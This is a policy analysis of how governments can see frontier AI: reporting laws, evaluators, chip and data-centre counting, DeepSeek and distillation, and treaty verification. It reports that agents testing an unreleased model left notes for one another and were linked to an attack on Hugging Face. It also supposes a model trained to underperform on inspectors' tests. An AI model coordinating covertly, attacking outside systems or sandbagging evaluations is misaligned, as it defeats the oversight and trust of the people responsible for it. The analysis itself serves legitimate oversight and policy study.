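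Anthropic did not deny that the government should have such a power. It wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), a press release carried by EIN Presswire. The White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, and OpenAI said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

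### Reporting duties in the states and abroad

Some of the rules that reach furthest into companies come from American states. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how laws passed or proposed in 2025 treat models that a company uses only internally.

California's SB 53 explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from this use every three months and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The state does not receive the underlying test data and has no independent way to check the summaries. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months holds, the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete grows by more than half between summaries.

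New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also requires developers to register, so the state knows which companies to ask. California has no register but protects employees who report problems. Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law. Neither law defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before the rules on internal use apply.

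The European Union's AI Act may also apply to internal models, because it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. There is a narrow exception for systems built solely for scientific research. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Under the accompanying code of practice, a developer writes a detailed report on a model when placing it on the market. For a model that stays internal, the main document is a general description of the company's safety procedures. Developers have to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide which changes count.

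Britain's AISI relies on voluntary access. It has published more about the cyber skills of American models than CAISI has, which suggests that a well-funded tester can learn a lot without legal powers. But AISI still depends on companies to tell it which models exist.

China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, require security assessments and official filings for certain services offered to the public. They exempt companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public, so on paper Beijing, like Washington, can miss models that companies keep in-house. Beijing may well learn more through informal pressure on its companies, but outsiders have little evidence of how much.

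Deadlines for reporting incidents help only after a company has noticed one. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face attack back to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, about eleven weeks later. A 72-hour limit starting that day would have required a report by 23 July, and a 15-day limit by 4 August, both too late to warn anyone in May or June.

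### Knowing about a model and being able to use it

A government can know what a company's model can do and still be unable to use it. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. That article dates the break to February, while *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* dates the dispute and a complete ban on military use to March. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

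About a month later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that AISI found to be the best at attacking networks. An analyst counting the models held by American companies would have credited the United States with it, but to count what the American armed forces could use, the analyst would have had to find out whether the ban still applied.

The memorandum of 5 June addressed the same question without naming any company. It requires contracts or other means that prevent suppliers from disabling, degrading or materially changing, without the government's knowledge and approval, any AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing or sharing intelligence about threats, so officials could keep evaluating a company's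 models after the military stopped buying them.

The government argues that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how the military uses its weapons, and that a supplier able to switch off a system during a war is a danger. The company argues that nobody has to sell a product for a purpose they consider unsafe or wrong. Overly strict terms could also reduce the state's capability by driving away the developer with the best model.

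Even when a company is willing to supply its models, purchasing processes and limited computing power can restrict the government's access. The memorandum gives agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that national security staff can use models as capable as those the public already has. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, partly because it doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

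In June 2026, Washington could order Anthropic to switch off its best models, but it could not make the company supply them for whatever military purpose the government chose. It also had no standing right to be told about the company's next models.

### Evaluators, auditors and compulsory reports

Of the proposals, placing independent evaluators inside the companies would give the most direct access to internal models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both promoted using outside evaluators. An evaluator working in the laboratory could see a model during training and notice when staff start to rely on it. Kwon and Casper point to a precedent in nuclear power, where federal inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in.

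Those inspectors have legal authority, whereas AI companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them, as the Associated Press notes. Evaluators also sign confidentiality agreements. METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing its results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless such agreements allow evaluators to inform the government, officials may learn nothing from the evaluators' presence.

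The voluntary accord of 29 September provides for outside auditors, but the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. An auditor could establish whether a company follows its own safety procedures without measuring what its models can do. Logan Koepke of the technology non-profit Upturn asks what role remains for government testers if the largest companies rely on internal teams and hired evaluators.

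The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a public alternative, in which federally funded research centres such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory would serve as independent assessors. It objects that under the June order the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation accepts that another layer of review takes time and money but considers this manageable. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

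The NSA has the same legitimate reason as CAISI to keep its test tasks from developers, and publishing them could also show foreign attackers which skills worry the agency most. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the framework. The government could publish the definition of a covered model, the qualifications for trusted partners and the number of models reviewed without revealing any test questions. The federation wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

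Compulsory reporting would cover models that companies prefer not to disclose. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill proposed in 2025, would let regulators demand code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper find that it could penalise a company only after the company had released a system, and that regulators would first need to know whom to ask. A newer bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give oversight to a civilian-led body. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that a civilian agency can be seen and questioned, unlike the national security apparatus.

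*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* raises the usual objections that government tests would slow American companies down and that the largest companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. The second is plausible, since only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the August framework. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. It may have done so in the public interest, but an agency whose budget depends on support from the companies it tests has a reason to be lenient with them.

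The objection about delay applies mainly to tests that must finish before a release. A company could send the government a short notice when its staff begin to use a new model, along with any test results it already has, without delaying the release. Officials would still have to define what counts as a new model, because developers keep training their existing ones, and CAISI would need enough staff to read the notices and check some of them.

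## Counting chips and data centres instead of models

A government with no access to internal models can still count the machines that train and run them. More compute has usually meant better models, and chips and data centres are much easier to find than model weights. Analysts can test this approach on the United States and China by comparing the chips each country has with the models it has released.

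### The case for counting compute

Very few companies make advanced AI chips. The best ones come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. According to 80,000 Hours, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for producing them, and the chips also need a kind of very fast memory that China can't make enough of. An analyst can therefore learn a lot about the world's stock of chips from a few companies' accounts. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, has said that four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the big American cloud companies, then checks the result against their spending on equipment (*Methodology*, 2026). It estimates that five of these companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

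Developers can use more compute to train larger models on more data (Barnett, 2025). They also need it for experiments, which take up most of their computing budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute is the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

A chip count also avoids several problems with testing models. It has no maximum score, so it can't saturate, and nobody has to choose a harness. It includes the chips a company uses for internal models, even if the company never mentions those models. It also gives some warning, because a large data centre is visible during construction. The warning is shorter than it was for missile sites, though. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

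### From a satellite image to a number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch first finds a data centre through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research. It then studies commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements, and uses models to estimate the site's power, compute and cost.

Cooling equipment is the main clue in the images. Chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and a large site needs massive, hard-to-hide chillers to remove it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. An analyst can count the chillers, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work out roughly how much power the chips can use. Analysts can check this estimate against permits. TechSpot reports that Epoch used images, land-use maps and permits for gas turbines to estimate that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws 691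 megawatts.

In the last step, Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power each chip requires. If the owner hasn't disclosed which chips it installed, Epoch assumes they are the types that company mostly buys. It gives the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same compute.

Epoch AI had satellite images and regulatory filings for Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. Its *Google Omaha* puts the power available to the computing equipment at 237 megawatts. Epoch thinks the site contains four types of Google's own chips, and it uses their efficiency to estimate a total of 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,190 watts for each one.

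Identifying the chips matters as much as measuring the power. Epoch expects Omaha's power to rise by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, to 395 megawatts, but its compute to rise four and a half times, to 904,000 H100-equivalents. That would reduce the power per H100-equivalent to about 440 watts. An analyst who measured the power correctly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could misestimate the compute by a factor of nearly three.

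Power capacity can also mislead in comparisons between countries. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts, or 72 per cent of Omaha's power. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its compute at only 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 41 per cent of Omaha's, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Assuming that Horinger's chips were as efficient as Omaha's would overstate its compute by about three-quarters. Epoch also used company statements for Horinger, whereas it had regulatory filings for Omaha.

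Outsiders can only partly check these estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch finds that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own estimates, ranks it fourth. Disagreements like this hardly affect a comparison with China, because the gap is much larger. Epoch estimates Horinger's compute at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

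A satellite image doesn't show who is using the chips or for what. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of the Omaha data centre. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch lists its user as Anthropic, so counting chips by owner would attribute them to the wrong company.

### The DeepSeek R1 surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 rivalled o1, OpenAI's first such model. Anyone who judged China by its chips had little reason to expect a model so close to the best American ones, because the United States had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

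The investor Marc Andreessen described DeepSeek's R1 as AI's Sputnik moment. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street history, according to Persuasion's *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Rules of AI*. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had not expected R1, The Cipher Brief reported. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a passage inferring that American intelligence agencies had given no warning of DeepSeek's achievement.

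Much of the shock came from the reported cost of about $6 million. The more precise figure was $5.6 million, and it was for V3, the model that DeepSeek developed into R1. According to PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026), V3's training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. The figure therefore covers the computing time for V3's final training but leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

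Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, called DeepSeek's $5.6 million claim "categorically false" because the infrastructure for such work typically costs hundreds of millions. The figure can still be correct as the cost of one training run, but it should not have been compared with American companies' entire budgets.

Computing operations allow a fairer comparison than cost. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek's efficiency was therefore impressive, but its advantage was much smaller than the dollar figures suggested. Part of that advantage came from following OpenAI, which had already shown that reasoning models work.

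V3's training run would also have been nearly impossible to spot from space. Its 2.788 million chip-hours, spread over two months, would require about 1,900 chips. At Omaha's rate of 1,190 watts per chip, they would draw 2.3 megawatts, about a hundredth of Omaha's power.

A count of China's chips was a better guide to how many people the country could serve than to how good its best model could be. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that six months after the DeepSeek shock, users of Chinese models were complaining of slow responses and usage limits. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a new model to avoid such problems.

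### Sixteen times the compute

By 2026 most broad estimates put China six to eight months behind the United States. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated the lag that China's chip shortage alone should cause. According to ChinaTalk's account of the calculation, the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation from American models shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

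The relationship between compute and time can be written as

lag in months = 12 × log R / log g,

where *R* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and *g* is how many times the frontier's effective compute grows each year. Effective compute combines the number of chips with the efficiency of training methods. A 16-fold advantage and a 13-month lead imply that *g* is about 13. To halve the lag to 6.5 months, *R* has to fall from 16 to 4, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

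Both inputs are uncertain. A 16-fold advantage would imply a lead of 21 months if *g* were 5, but 10 months if *g* were 30. Estimates of *R* also vary, partly because they count different things. The table converts four of them into leads in months, using the value of *g* implied by IFP's figures.

| Comparison | US advantage | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI compute by country, Federal Reserve, October 2025 | 5.3 times (74% against 14%) | 8 months |
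| AI compute by country since 2022, Epoch AI | 7 times (72% against 10%) | 9 months |
| Frontier labs and "compute-poor" labs, Epoch AI | about 10 times | 11 months |
| Top US labs and Chinese labs, IFP | 16 times | 13 months |

The Federal Reserve's figures, which Just Security cites, imply a lead close to the observed one, leaving almost no gap to attribute to distillation. But national totals include many chips that have little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses. IFP was therefore right to compare labs instead of countries, but its ratio is harder to check because outsiders have to work out who is using which chips.

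### How much of the difference distillation explains

The evidence that distillation works is strong for small models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Epoch AI's analysis of similar experiments finds that distilling R1 into another company's models saved several times the compute on GPQA, a set of science questions, and far more on a mathematics test. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it, which is consistent with IFP's fourfold estimate.

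Anthropic says five Chinese companies gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of data, and says that MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic has accused, may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory that calls distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy, PJ Media reported. The agencies say DeepSeek used it to train both V3 and R1. If so, DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure also left out some of the cost of developing the American models that DeepSeek learned from.

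But having the data doesn't show how much it improved the models, and the experiments may be a poor guide. They mostly involve student models smaller than their teacher, and the students could learn from the teacher's full reasoning, which American companies now hide. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes the first round of training on another model's answers as the start of "a long, strenuous process". The developer still has to produce and filter more data, then train the model extensively by trial and error. Lambert also thinks Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have helped train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

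Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation helps a model learn to reason quickly but denies that it is the main cause of Chinese progress. Fudan University (2026) objects to American companies describing a "widely accepted industry technique" as theft. Neither Anthropic nor a leading Chinese university is neutral. IFP's estimate also has fewer independent supporters than it seems, because 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk both took it from IFP, and Saif Khan, who told the Hindustan Times that China's lag could almost double without distillation, has written for IFP.

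Chinese labs may also use their chips more efficiently. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that China's AI industry focuses on efficiency partly because of limited access to compute and capital, and partly because of government priorities. Epoch AI doubts that this gives Chinese labs much of an advantage, because labs with more chips can run more experiments, probably have the best researchers, and can copy the methods that Chinese labs publish.

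Followers save time and money by copying. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese labs can wait a few months and buy training data and practice environments at a fraction of the original price. It therefore suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months in total from American work, only part of it through distillation.

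How labs divide compute between developing models and serving customers could also explain part of the difference. Suppose an American lab has 16 units of compute and spends a quarter of them on development, while a Chinese lab has one unit and spends half. The American lab's advantage in development is then 8 to 1, which implies a lead of about 10 months instead of 13. Releasing weights makes it easier for the Chinese lab to devote a larger share to development, because other companies can serve the model on their own chips.

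The observed lag could also be an underestimate. Adding ChinaTalk's two extra months for internal models would raise it to about nine months, leaving only four months to explain.

The autumn of 2026 provided a partial test of IFP's claim. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. If IFP is right and the defences hold, China's lag should grow towards 13 months. But Washington also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has delayed releases as a result. A larger gap in 2027 could come from either the defences or the chip rules.

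### Chips that the count misses

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. That leaves about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from other sources, so China's total could be between 1.6 and 2.9 million. By IFP's conversion, that gap equals nearly three months of progress.

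Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can help detect smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. The evidence is indirect, because customs offices can also record the same goods differently, and it covers only one route. If the servers cost $40,000 per H100-class chip, $3.2 billion would buy 80,000 chips, about an eighth of Epoch's median estimate.

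Chinese companies get more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them in, according to 80,000 Hours. US rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to these companies, but they could legally rent the same chips in other countries. Tencent rents from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented capacity is in south-east Asia. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with the trained model. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, enough to repeat V3's training in about seven weeks. A count by location would credit those chips to Malaysia, even though engineers from Beijing were using them.

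Uncertainty about China's own chip production is a smaller problem for the count, because even a large error in estimates of Huawei's output probably would not change the national comparison much. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte, giving it a roughly hundredfold advantage in compute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

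Counting only the legal chips inside China's borders understates its capability, because the count misses smuggled chips and those rented abroad. The size of the error can change quickly. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, China's recorded server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Smuggling may have declined, or smugglers may have found unrecorded routes.

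### What a rival could observe

In early 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that depends on states being able to see their rivals' AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state seems close to building a superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, its rivals sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by force. Each state knows this, so it does not try to get far ahead.

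Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals can see enough for this to work, because states have a strong reason to watch each other's AI programmes and can monitor chips, data centres and the activities of leading scientists. Their proposal also relies on the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging an AI project by cyberattack. They accept that governments need better ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services, and suggest that AI systems could help with verification in the far future, if development comes to need less compute.

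In the August 2025 AI Frontiers article that discusses R1, Arnold objected that a state watching a rival stockpile chips might attack a harmless national cloud service, or might miss a new training method and let the rival win. His first reason is that chips and data centres may not track progress towards superintelligence, since algorithms and data can matter as much. He also argues that a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to notice, and that a rival would have to watch many labs at many sites. He warns that spying can itself raise tensions, because spies who monitor a project can also steal from it.

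R1 is Arnold's main example of the first problem, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because DeepSeek was following OpenAI, and following takes less compute than leading. MAIM is meant to stop a state from getting far ahead, which may well require a very large data centre, and analysts are good at finding those. A defender of MAIM could also point out that satellite monitoring carries no risk of theft, which reduces the fourth problem.

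Arnold is more convincing about what happens inside the data centre. Epoch AI can estimate Omaha's compute but can only guess whether Google DeepMind uses it, and most AI compute probably serves purposes other than frontier AI. A government that relied on images could list every site capable of a dangerous project, but most of them would be harmless. It would need spies to choose a target, and Chinese labs are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, according to AI Frontiers. The errors could be worse than those in the missile-gap estimates, because a state might act on them within days.

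### Checking an agreement

States could instead agree on limits and verify them, as the United States and Russia did under New START. The access inspectors would need depends on what the agreement limits.

| Limit | What inspectors could check | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, or size of data centres | Sales records, serial numbers, satellite images, site visits | None |
| Compute in one training run | Which chips worked together, and for how long | None to the weights, but inspectors need trustworthy records of the chips' work |
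| Dangerous abilities | Their own tests of the model | Yes |
| Use of AI agents for AI research | What the agents did | Yes, and to the company's internal records |

The first limit most resembles New START. It would also be the easiest to evade with smuggled chips, unless inspectors could trace every chip from the factory. A treaty that counted only declared data centres would miss the smuggled chips.

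Counting chips does not verify the second limit, because a large site can finish a training run quickly. The American reporting requirement of 2023 began at 10²⁶ operations. If Omaha's chips worked as fast as DeepSeek's apparently did, they could perform that many in about two weeks. Satellite images cannot show whether the site spent those two weeks training a new model or answering customers' questions. By Epoch's median estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China, even a tenth of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks if they were all in one place.

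Chips could in principle keep a secure record of their own work, including a digital fingerprint of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors could then check a developer's account of a training run without seeing the weights themselves. The record would have to withstand tampering by a government that owns the chips.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve, because developers can get the same ability from fewer operations. Barnett calls this algorithmic progress and treats it as the second route to more capable AI. R1 needed only about 4 per cent of the 2023 threshold, and Epoch AI guesses that o1 needed about 40 per cent, so both models at the centre of the surprise in January 2025 would have been exempt.

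Some newer proposals rely less on compute limits. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to set thresholds for when AI systems that do AI research become dangerous, and to develop verification technology for states that distrust each other. Chip records could show that a company was using a lot of compute, but inspectors would need to see what the AI systems were doing to know whether it was research.

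Testing a model for dangerous abilities raises all the problems of elicitation, since a developer could give inspectors a poor harness or a model trained to do badly on the tests. It also requires a state to let a rival's inspectors use its best model. The inspectors could use every answer they received to train a model of their own, even without access to the weights.
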